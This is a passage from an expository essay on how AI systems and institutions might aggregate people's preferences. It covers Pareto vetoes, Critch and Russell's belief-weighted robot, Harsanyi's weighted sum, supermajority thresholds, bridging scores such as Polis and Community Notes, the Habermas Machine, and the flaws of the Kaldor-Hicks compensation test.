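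The commenter replied that Bob might change his mind on reflection, and CEV is supposed to follow what people would want after reflecting. Cederborg answered that everyone like Bob would have to change, since one holdout is enough to block a Pareto improvement. The commenter then proposed a baseline in which the AI already exists but does nothing, so that Bob can't object to its existence. In response, Cederborg imagined a second Bob, who accepts an idle AI but objects to one that acts without punishing heretics.

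The commenter had earlier estimated a 20 percent chance that objections like Bob's leave no Pareto improvements. They next suggested ignoring any wish that another person suffer. People could still object to Dave cracking his knuckles, but not to Dave being happy. Cederborg responded with an example of two believers who want the same ancient stones for two different temples. Neither wishes anyone harm, but each would reject an AI that built the other's temple.

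True fanatics can matter even if they are rare, though another reader thought otherwise. In Yudkowsky's example they are only 1 percent of the population, but they threaten enough harm to outweigh their small numbers.

Cederborg seems right that almost nothing can pass if going against any conviction can count as a loss and everybody has a veto. But this is mainly a reason to limit which preferences count. As Cederborg notes, economists who call a policy a Pareto improvement already ignore the preferences of people who want heretics to burn in hell, usually without saying so. The designer of a payback rule could exclude such preferences openly by counting only the coins each person receives.

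Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to ignore a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of the AI taking it into account. This resembles Sen's protection of private choices, and it would take away the fanatic's power to threaten. Someone would still have to decide which preferences are "about" a particular person, and the remedy wouldn't settle the temple dispute, which isn't about anyone in particular.

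### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Sometimes everybody agrees to a change only because somebody is mistaken. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, while Bill thinks the chance is one third. If they bet their dollars on it, each expects to end up with 2/3 × $2 = $1.33. Both prefer to bet, so the bet is a Pareto improvement judged by their own beliefs. Yet they will have $2 between them whatever happens, and they can't both be right about the odds. It is different when someone trades a banana for an apple because she likes apples better, since tastes can't be mistaken in the way beliefs can.

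Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbor. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and techniques to sweep away a backward way of life, and others because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to their traditions. Mongin argues that an international organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, though it isn't a reason to refuse either.

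*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. For each man, winning is worth 1, calling off the duel is worth 0, and losing, which is fatal, is worth −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. Both men are at least 85 percent confident of winning, but they can't both be right, because their chances can't add up to more than 100 percent.

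People may be entitled to make foolish bets with their own money. But a designer who calls a rule better for the group is claiming more than that people are entitled to accept it, and their acceptance is weak support for the claim if it rests on contradictory beliefs.

To exclude such cases, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) require that everyone prefer the change and that there be at least one belief about the odds under which everyone would still prefer it. The oil bet fails because Ann gains only if the chance of expensive oil is above one half, and Bill only if it is below. But suppose a company's founder thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success, an investor thinks 30 percent, and both would sign the same contract at either figure. Their deal passes because it doesn't depend on their disagreement. An outsider can apply this test without knowing what anyone believes, as long as she knows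 how much each outcome is worth to them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) examines a different restriction, which respects unanimity when people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes.

Even when people agree about the odds, they can all be wrong. Mongin imagines an urn in which most balls are black and a few, say 10 percent, are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both draw white. Each thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other drew black, so each believes that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Only someone who drew white would believe this, so an organizer who hears both opinions can work out that two white balls were drawn. Two is even, so the unanimous opinion is wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this problem as "complementary ignorance".

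In Mongin's example, the mistake disappears once the two people hear each other's opinions. People should therefore have a chance to share what they know before they approve a rule. The players in Democratic AI had no such chance before they voted.

### An AI that settles bets

An AI that serves people with different beliefs will place bets on their behalf if it aims for Pareto efficiency. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. To each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. But if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed correctly, each expects

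0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

which is more than the 20 they would get from an even split.

A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed weights can't offer them this deal. If Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If her share is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. At the exact cutoffs, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving one of them all of it, but either way one of them does worse than under the bet.

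Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-efficient AI must shift its weights as it learns. It judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and it gives person *i* a weight of

*w*<sub>i</sub> × *P*<sub>i</sub>(observations)

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the starting weight and *P*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the person assigned in advance to what the AI has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 percent of the total weight, so she gets the whole cake. If the same thing happened with a second, independent prediction, her weight would be 81 times his.

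Critch and Russell hope that such terms would persuade rival companies or countries to share one AI instead of racing to build their own. Each side would expect to do well because it trusts its own predictions. Critch and Russell note that the parties would also have to honor the agreement after the bets are settled, which would be hard for Bob once he has lost nearly all his influence.

The bet is harder to defend as a way of making the group better off. If we can add Alice's and Bob's utilities, the even split is worth 40 in total and the bet only 30, whatever the color of the cake. The bet also fails the test that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose, because no single probability of red would make both prefer it. Alice prefers it only if that probability is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. Over many decisions, people with poor information would keep losing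 influence, even though they need food and housing as much as anyone else.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

When everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, and Critch and Russell's result reduces to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Suppose that each person ranks risky options by expected utility, that the group's ranking does the same, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

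*W* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*U*<sub>n</sub>

The indifference condition means that *W* can depend only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each member an expected utility halfway between their utilities for the two options, so *W* for the toss must also be halfway between its values for the two options. This rules out, for instance, multiplying two people's utilities. If one option gives them 4 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 4, the product is 0 for both, so a coin toss between the options should also be worth 0 to the group. But each person's expected utility from the toss is 2, so the product is 4. A weighted sum never produces this contradiction.

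If the group must also approve every Pareto improvement, all the weights have to be positive, but the theorem does not restrict them further. In the common-fund game, with coins as utility and equal weights, the proportional rule scores 25.6 and the relative rule scores 22.6. The relative rule scores higher if each poorer player's weight is more than about 1.55 times the rich player's. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing among Pareto efficient outcomes, which the Pareto standard alone could not do.

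Setting all the weights to 1 doesn't avoid this choice. Equal weights mean something only when everyone's utility is on a common scale, and finding that scale requires the comparison between people that Robbins doubted.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, which *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes. He argued that someone judging impartially should imagine having the same chance of being any member of the group, and would then want the highest average utility. But to calculate that average, she has to know how Ann's utility under a rule compares with Ben's.

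The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. In their 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues drop this assumption and apply the indifference condition only to options whose probabilities nobody disputes. The group's utility is still a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted sum of their beliefs. Without further conditions, all of the weight can go to one person.

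## Requiring more than a majority, or agreement across groups

Many groups choose a standard between majority approval, under which 51 people can overrule 49, and the Pareto standard, under which one person can stop the other 99. They may require two thirds or four fifths of the votes, or look for support from each of several camps.

### How many votes to require

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of how to choose the required share of votes in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which proposals will come up. She weighs the harm she can expect from decisions made against her wishes against the time and effort of reaching a decision. The expected harm shrinks as the required share rises, and disappears once nothing can pass without her vote. The time and effort grow with the required share,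 and grow fastest near unanimity, where each remaining holdout can bargain for more. She should choose the share that minimizes the sum of the two.

Suppose the required share is *q*, the expected harm is *S* × (1 − *q*), where *S* stands for the stakes, and reaching a decision costs 10 × *q*². The total

*S* × (1 − *q*) + 10 × *q*²

is smallest when *q* = *S* / 20. Stakes of 12 call for a threshold of 60 percent, stakes of 16 for 80 percent, and stakes of 20 or more for unanimity. These curves are invented, but they show why Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about one half. They expected a group to use different thresholds for different decisions, with the highest for those that could take away people's property or basic rights.

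Their account includes the harm of unwanted decisions but not the harm of failing to make a wanted one. We can count both in Rae's committee of five, whose members' opinions are as random as coin tosses. If a proposal needs three votes, a member who opposes it sees it pass anyway with probability 5/16, and a member who favors it sees it fail with the same probability. With four votes, the figures are 1/16 and 11/16, and with five they are 0 and 15/16. If the two outcomes are equally bad, requiring three votes is best, as Rae found. Requiring four is best if an unwanted decision is between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a missed one, and requiring unanimity is best only if it is more than 4 times as bad.

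### Wicksell's taxes

Buchanan drew on the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In 1896, Wicksell proposed that a parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only if nearly all members agreed.

Suppose street lamps cost 90 coins and are worth 50 to Ann, 40 to Ben and 10 to Cat. If each pays a tax of 30, Ann and Ben outvote Cat, who loses 20. But if they pay 45, 36 and 9 instead, all three gain. Wicksell argued that whenever a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the taxes can win everyone's approval. If the lamps are worth only 40, 35 and 5, the equal tax still wins by 2 votes to 1, although the lamps cost 90 and are worth only 80 in total. No division of the cost would satisfy all three, so Wicksell's rule stops the project.

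People who know this have a reason to understate what the lamps are worth to them, since that could lower their tax. Requiring slightly less than unanimity gives people less to gain by holding out, but it also means a proposal can pass even if a few people lose.

### Whom a high threshold protects

Wicksell conceded that a just tax presupposes a just distribution of property. Like the Pareto standard, a high threshold favors the status quo. If a change needs 80 percent of the votes in a group of 100, 21 people can keep a rule that 79 want to replace. The US Senate long required a two-thirds vote to end debate on a bill, and for decades Southern senators used this requirement to block federal laws against lynching. A group can weaken the status quo's advantage by letting rules expire unless broad support renews them, but it must then decide what happens if nothing passes.

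A threshold also doesn't protect a minority that is too small to block a vote. If a rule needs four-fifths approval, 80 people in a group of 100 can pass it over the objections of the other 20. In the four-player fund game, a three-quarters threshold still lets the other three players outvote the rich player, and any higher threshold requires unanimity.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a group should consent to, leaving the choice among them for later. They prove that a fixed approval threshold is the only method that judges each option separately, treats all voters alike, treats options alike if everyone values them equally, and never drops an option because one more person approves of it. However, a threshold counts 20 scattered objections the same as objections from 20 people who agree that the option is among the worst.

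Dong and colleagues therefore study veto power proportional to a group's size. A group that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block an option if none of its members approve of it and they all rank more than a share 1 − *s* of the options above it. With ten options, 25 people out of 100 who share a ranking can block the two they like least. If three of the ten would hurt them, they can't block the third, so whoever writes the list can use up a minority's vetoes by adding variants of a harmful rule. Dong and colleagues prefer a version in which blocking power also depends on how many people approve of the option.

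### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis, an online discussion tool that helped shape Taiwan's rules for ride-sharing, looks for comments that appeal to every camp. Participants submit comments and vote on other people's, and the software groups people who vote alike. If *A* of the *N* votes from a group are in favor of a comment, the estimated probability that a member agrees with it is

(*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

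The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. The comment's score is the product of the estimates for all the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents this score as a way to counter the "tyranny of the majority".

Remesh, a platform the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, instead scores a comment by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. The table shows both scores for four invented proposals in a population split into groups of 80 and 20 people.

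| Proposal | Votes from the 80 | Votes from the 20 | Total votes | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 82 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| B | 52 | 14 | 66 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| D | 24 | 20 | 44 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Proposal A comes first in a plain vote, but both scores rank it last, behind a proposal that most people reject. One more supporter raises the approval rate by 5 percentage points in the small group but only 1.25 points in the large one.

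The two scores rank B and C differently. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Structure of Bridging* that, for a given number of supporters, the Remesh score is highest when the approval *rate* is the same in both groups, and the Polis score is highest when the *number* of supporters in each group is as equal as possible. C, with 40 and 20 supporters, therefore gets a higher Polis score than a proposal with 48 and 12, even though that proposal has 60 percent support in each group.

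The scores also depend on how the software draws the groups. Suppose it had sorted the same 100 people into two mixed groups, each with 40 people from the large camp and 10 from the small one. Suppose also that each proposal's supporters in each camp were split evenly between the groups. Proposal A would get 41 votes out of 50 in both groups and a Polis score of 0.65, while B would get 33 in each and score 0.43, so A would now win without anyone changing their vote. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group*, there is no single right way to find the groups.

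Blair and colleagues propose splitting people by their votes on each comment in turn, measuring how well a proposal does on both sides of every split, and averaging the results, so that the score doesn't rely on one division. In tests on French election data and a Polis discussion of Seattle's minimum wage, this was more robust to missing votes than the Polis method. The score still depends on the list of comments. If half of them concern parking, disagreements about parking make up half of the average.

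An extreme group can exploit a score of this kind. Suppose the 20 vote against everything except their own demand, which only 5 of the other 80 support. The demand, with 25 supporters, gets a Polis score of 0.07, while a proposal backed by all 80 and none of the 20 gets 0.04. In a discussion tool, this might only put an odd comment near the top of a list. An optimizer that used the score as its objective would select the demand over the proposal, and the 20 would have a good reason to keep rejecting everything else.

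### Bridging without fixed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, places people on a scale instead of sorting them into groups. Users write notes that correct misleading posts, and others rate how helpful the notes are. The software predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

*μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

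Here *μ* is the general level of ratings and *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generously the user tends to rate. The two *f* terms are the user's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from the ratings. Their product is positive when user and note are on the same side, so it accounts for support that comes from shared views. The remaining term, *i*<sub>n</sub>, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. In the model that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reproduces, a note counts as helpful if *i*<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.40.

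To see the effect on proposal A, leave out *μ*, *i*<sub>u</sub> and the penalties that keep the estimates small, and place the 80 people at +1 and the 20 at −1. The average rating is 1 in the first camp and 0.1 in the second, so

*i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>n</sub> = 1 and *i*<sub>n</sub> − *f*<sub>n</sub> = 0.1

which gives *i*<sub>n</sub> = 0.55, halfway between the two camps' averages. Proposal B gets 0.675 and overtakes it. But if the camps were at +0.5 and −2, A would get 0.82 and B 0.66, exactly their shares of the plain vote. Where the software puts the middle of the scale can thus matter as much as where Polis draws its groups.

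The scale may also miss a disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found that it predicted new ratings better with a second scale. The first scale separates left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two people with the same politics can differ greatly in that trust, and a system with one scale can't give a note credit for appealing to both.

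Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that caused the least disagreement on the second scale and 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. The divisive notes had low general appeal in the two-scale model as well, and some may have been less helpful, so the gap doesn't prove that X wrongly held notes back.

Requiring agreement across camps also means that most notes never appear. X published only about 11 percent of the notes in the data. In small language communities, the main obstacle to publication is a shortage of ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries that found the system does too little about polarizing content around elections. They also cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appear.

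### An AI that writes the proposal

These scores can only rank proposals that somebody has already made, whereas a language model can write new ones. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built such a system at DeepMind. Small groups of people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model drafted 16 consensus statements, and a second model predicted from each person's opinion how much that person would agree with each draft. The system then chose the draft with the highest group welfare, *W*. For predicted agreement scores *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>n</sub>,

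*W* = [(*u*<sub>1</sub><sup>1−α</sup> + … + *u*<sub>n</sub><sup>1−α</sup>) / *n*]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

where α sets how much inequality counts against a draft. At α = 0, *W* is the average, the utilitarian choice. As α approaches 1, it becomes the *n*th root of the product of the scores, and as α grows without limit, it becomes the lowest score, a standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls. If one draft scores 7, 7, 7 and 1 and another scores 5 with all four people, the average favors the first draft, and the other two measures favor the second.

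In the experiment, however, the choice among these three measures made no reliable difference. Drafts chosen for their average score did at least as well with the most dissatisfied member as drafts chosen to suit that member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the measures largely selected for the same thing. That is plausible for statements, because better wording can please everybody at once, but it would be a mistake to expect the same when a system divides coins.

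The statements reflected the opinions of the people in the group. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement with the result was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. On questions that had divided a group, at least one of the system's statements won everyone's agreement 41 percent of the time. But a consensus statement could take a side. In one group, three people opposed a ban on smoking in the home and one favored it. The chosen statement rejected the ban, and the person who favored the ban somewhat disagreed with the statement.

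### The Habermas Machine

The successor to this system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, in groups of about five.

Members first write their opinions in private. The system drafts many group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses these critiques to draft new statements, and a second election picks the final one.

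Like votes, rankings don't require comparing how strongly people feel. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that rankings leave less room for exaggeration than scores do. The drawback is that the selection step is majoritarian. Their example, the Schulze method, chooses any statement that would beat each of the others in a majority vote, so a draft that three of five members rank first wins.

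In 75 groups, the researchers made one member the mediator and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time. This lead was modest, the human mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements after critiques. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

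The critiques gave minority views more weight in the revised statements. To measure this, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time. Apparently the first statement pleased the majority, the minority objected, and the revised statement met some of the objections without losing the majority's support.

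The members' own views moved the other way. Over the whole process, the initial majority grew in about 30 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. Groups also became less divided, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. A minority can therefore have more influence on the text while losing supporters, and measuring that influence doesn't show whether those who switched were persuaded by a good argument or gave in.

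The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All of this evidence comes from the team that built the machine.

### When agreement says too little

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted people to organize discussion around reaching consensus, and that optimizing for it may conflict with the freedom to reason together.

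The 2026 article on AI mediation warns that in large groups, optimizing for endorsement could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". A statement about taxes can win wide support by leaving out the rates, but a tax schedule has to specify them. An AI's success at writing statements that people endorse is therefore weak evidence that it could find a rule the same people would accept.

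*Beyond Majority*, an MIT Media Lab thesis, comes closer to rule design by using language models to rewrite policy proposals so that agreement between groups rises while each proposal's purpose stays the same. The best rewrite raised agreement among simulated respondents, but the simulation matched real opinion poorly. In a survey of real people, 58 percent agreed with a rewritten proposal. Nobody asked a comparable group about the original at the same time, so the figure doesn't show whether rewriting helped.

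For larger groups, the 2026 article suggests working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. This keeps each step small enough for people to check. But if every stage followed its majority, 216 residents could decide the outcome for all 1,000 by holding six of the ten seats at six of the ten tables in six of the ten clusters.

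## Where the compensation test breaks down

Votes and vetoes show who favors a rule, while the compensation test compares how much people gain and lose. A rule can therefore pass the test when most people oppose it, or fail when most people want it. If a new port saves 1,000 shoppers 50 coins each and costs 20 dockers 500 coins each, the total gain is 50,000 coins and the total loss is 10,000. A single docker could block the port under the Pareto standard, but the port passes the compensation test, so an adviser can recommend it without judging whether shoppers deserve cheap goods more than dockers deserve their wages. Governments apply the same idea in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's gains and losses in money.

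The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law attributes the test's problems to two assumptions of modern economics that it says "do not mesh well". The first is that utility shows only the order of a person's preferences, and the second is that money is measurable and comparable between people.

### Two changes that undo each other

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can approve a change and then approve undoing it. Suppose Ann and Ben divide two goods, x and y. Ann's utility is 2x + y and Ben's is x + 2y.

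| Situation | Ann holds | Ben holds | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1x | 1x, 1y | 2 | 3 |
| State B | 1x, 1y | 1y | 3 | 2 |
| State B, if Ann gives Ben 0.75y | 1x, 0.25y | 1.75y | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| State A, if Ben gives Ann 0.75x | 1.75x | 0.25x, 1y | 3.5 | 2.25 |

Moving from A to B helps Ann and hurts Ben, but in B Ann could give Ben 0.75y and both would be better off than in A, so the move passes the test. Moving back helps Ben and hurts Ann, but in A Ben could give Ann 0.75x and both would be better off than in B, so this move passes too. A system that adopted every change the test approves would switch between A and B forever.

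The contradiction arises even though the division of goods in each state is Pareto efficient. The cause is that A contains more x and B contains more y. B's goods would best suit a group in which Ben has the larger share, but Ann has the larger share in B. The reverse is true of A. Redistributing either state's goods could therefore make both Ann and Ben better off than they are in the other state.

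### Stricter tests

Scitovsky's remedy was a double test, which approves a change only if the change passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. The double test doesn't rank A and B. But Gorman (1955) proved in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* that it isn't transitive. One state can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third.

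Two more states show how serious this problem can be. In C, Ann holds 1 unit of x and Ben holds 1.8 units of y. In D, Ann holds 1.8 units of x and Ben holds 1 unit of y.

| Change | Utilities before (Ann, Ben) | Utilities after (Ann, Ben) | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 2, 3 | 2, 3.6 | Ben gains and Ann loses nothing |
| C to B | 2, 3.6 | 3, 2 | B has 0.2y more, enough to make both better off than in C |
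| B to D | 3, 2 | 3.6, 2 | Ann gains and Ben loses nothing |
| D to A | 3.6, 2 | 2, 3 | A has 0.2x more, enough to make both better off than in D |

None of the four reversals passes, so the double test approves every step, and the group ends up where it started.

*Evaluation of Real National Income* (Samuelson, 1950) proposed a stricter standard. For any set of goods, the utility possibility frontier shows the most utility Ben can have at each level of Ann's. Samuelson required the whole frontier after a change to lie outside the frontier before it. If Ann has a utility of 2, Ben can have at most 3 with A's goods and 4 with B's. If she has 3.5, he can have at most 2.25 with A's goods and 1 with B's. The frontiers cross where each person has about 2.67, so Samuelson's standard doesn't rank the two sets of goods. Which set is better depends on how much Ann should have compared with Ben, which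 Kaldor wanted to leave to politics.

Samuelson's standard avoids contradictions but rarely ranks one option above another. It also requires knowing what everyone would want under every possible distribution of the goods. Nor does it protect losers. For example, the change from D to A meets the standard because A has more x and the same amount of y, but it cuts Ann's utility from 3.6 to 2.

### Adding up willingness to pay

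Economists rarely draw these frontiers. They estimate the most each winner would pay for a change, subtract the least each loser would accept in return, and approve the change if the result is positive. The economist Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the result can be positive even when the winners cannot compensate the losers.

Suppose Ann and Ben have only one unit of good x and one unit of good y between them. A change in the law transfers some of Ben's goods to Ann, and market prices adjust until neither wants to trade further.

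| | Ann holds | Ben holds | Price of x | Price of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5x | 0.5x, 1y | 1 | 2 |
| After | 1x, 0.5y | 0.5y | 2 | 1 |

At the new prices, Ann's goods are worth 2.5 coins. She could reach her old utility of 1 with 1 coin, so she would pay up to 1.5 coins for the change. Ben's goods are worth 0.5 coins, and his old utility of 2.5 would cost him 1.25, so he needs 0.75 in compensation. The sum is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, so the change appears to be a gain.

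But Ann can't compensate Ben and still come out ahead. With 1.25 coins he would buy 1.25y, and only 1y exists. The best Ann can do is restore his utility by giving him all the y and half the x, which puts her back where she began. The calculation uses prices that would change as soon as anyone tried to pay. Reversing the law also yields a sum of 0.75, so a system rewarded for each apparent gain could collect 1.5 per round trip by passing the same goods back and forth.

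The New Palgrave calls this inconsistency "the rule, not the exception" for moves between efficient outcomes if relative prices change and people substitute cheaper goods for dearer ones. Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) argue in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations* that a positive sum is necessary for compensation to be possible but doesn't guarantee it. Contradictions disappear only if all households have almost identical preferences of a special kind, which real households don't have. In *The Boadway Paradox Revisited*, Johansson and Kriström (2022) get the right answer by using a "compensated equilibrium", in which prices reflect the compensation. This solves the theoretical problem, but an analyst would have to predict prices in a market that never exists.

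None of these contradictions can occur if there is only one good, as in the common-fund game, or if relative prices stay the same.

### More of everything, and everyone worse off

The economist Gabriel Lozada (2021) proves that any change that increases the total amount of goods passes Kaldor's test, even if it makes everyone worse off. If there is more of at least one good and no less of any other, the group could give everyone what they had before and have something left over. The change passes because the test requires only that such a division be possible.

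Suppose Ann starts with 1x and Ben with 1y, for a utility of 2 each. A new rule raises production to 1.1x and 1.1y but gives all the y to Ann and all the x to Ben. Each person's utility falls to 1.1. The change still passes the compensation test because exchanging their goods would give each of them 2.2.

If Ann and Ben are allowed to trade, they will make the exchange themselves and the harm will disappear. The harm will last if the rule assigns things people can't trade, such as school places. The result also depends on which version of the test is used. Lozada's version requires only that some possible division would make everyone better off. The usual calculation compares what the winners would pay with the compensation the losers would need. It would reject this change because nobody wins, but it has Boadway's problem instead.

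Lozada finds the result unsurprising because the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 2001 that any method of judging policies by something other than people's welfare will sometimes violate the Pareto principle. The compensation test is such a method, since it judges a policy partly by divisions of goods that the policy won't bring about.

### Whose money counts

Even where the test gives consistent answers, it measures gains and losses by what people would pay or accept, and both amounts depend on wealth. Suppose aircraft noise bothers every household as much as losing 2 percent of its income. An airport can move a flight path away from one household that earns $200,000 a year and over nine that earn $20,000 each. The rich household would pay $4,000 for the change. Each of the nine would need about $408 to put up with the noise, or roughly $3,700 in total. The move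 passes the test, even though it exposes nine households to the noise instead of one.

If the rich household actually paid $430 to each of the others, all ten would be better off. That is a good argument for moving the flight path and making the payments, but it doesn't support moving the flight path without them.

Wealth also includes the rights that the rule itself assigns. Glick and Lozada quote the legal scholar Edwin Baker on two men dying in a desert with one barrel of water. If the water goes to whoever would pay more, the richer man gets it. But a right to the barrel is itself wealth, and a man who already owned it would be unlikely to sell it at any price. So who values the water more can depend on who owns it, and ownership is what the court or rule has to decide.

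The test may also reject every way of settling a dispute. In *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, Zerbe and Scott describe another of Baker's cases, in which two people each think they have an 80 percent chance of winning a property worth $100. Whoever wins gains $20 compared with what they expected, and the other loses $80, so the winner's gain is too small to compensate the loser.

Using money as the measure matters too. *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis* (Ellerman, 2014) takes an example from a textbook by the economist David Friedman. Mary values her apple at 50 cents, John values it at a dollar, and he buys it for 75 cents. Measured in money, moving the apple to John creates 50 cents of value, and the payment only redistributes wealth. Friedman notes that the gain would be the same if John stole the apple.

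Ellerman then measures everything in apples. To John, 75 cents is worth three quarters of an apple, while to Mary it is worth one and a half. Measured this way, the payment creates value and moving the apple only redistributes it. An economist who counted in apples could recommend that Mary take John's 75 cents and leave it to politics to decide who gets the apple. Both accounts describe the same trade, and the full trade is good for both people. The choice of unit matters only when someone proposes to carry out half of it.

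### Payments nobody makes

The economist Ian Little objected in 1950 that few people would call a community better off when the rich "could (but would not) overcompensate the poor" (quoted by HET Website). Amartya Sen later argued that the compensation test is unnecessary if the winners do compensate the losers, since the result is then a Pareto improvement, and that if they don't, nobody has given the losers a reason to regard the change as an improvement.

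The philosopher Jules Coleman argued that the losers have no reason to consent to a policy merely "in virtue of its potential to be something other than it is" (quoted in Lozada, *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making*, 2024). In practice, the winners often could not compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Zerbe and Scott argue that finding the losers, measuring their losses and paying them usually costs more than the project's whole net gain.

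HET Website suggests that the best defense of the test may be Kaldor's own, that it only shows what is economically possible and leaves the decision to policymakers. This works for a minister, who can read in a report that the dockers would lose 10,000 coins and decide to help them, but not for an optimizer that uses the test as its objective, because the rule is then selected by its score and no one weighs the losses afterwards. A person could review the final rule, but by then the optimizer has discarded rules with slightly smaller totals and far fewer losers.

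### Losses that money cannot repair

Money can't compensate for some losses. Suppose a rule would raise everyone else's income by $1 million in total but would kill one person who owns $20,000. No payment would make her accept the rule, so it fails Kaldor's version of the test, which requires that the winners could compensate her. It passes Hicks's version, which requires that she couldn't pay the others enough to give it up, because she can offer at most $20,000. The two versions disagree because her wealth limits what she can pay but not the payment she would require. Lozada therefore prefers the phrase "willingness and ability to pay". Poor residents of a polluted district may offer little for clean air because they have little, even if they want it badly.

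Kaldor's version seems to give the better answer in this case. But if many losses have no price, anyone who suffers one can veto a rule, and the test blocks almost all change, as the Pareto standard does. Someone who says that no sum would make up for a new bus stop outside her window might mean it, or might be bargaining.

Cost-benefit analysts avoid having to price a certain death by pricing small risks instead. If a rule exposes each of 100,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and each would accept the risk for $100, the rule passes if its gains exceed $10 million. On average, one person dies. If the designer knew in advance who would die, no amount of money would be enough to compensate that person, and the rule would fail. So the result depends on how precisely the designer can predict who will be harmed, and a system with good data on individuals may predict this better than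 the people themselves can.

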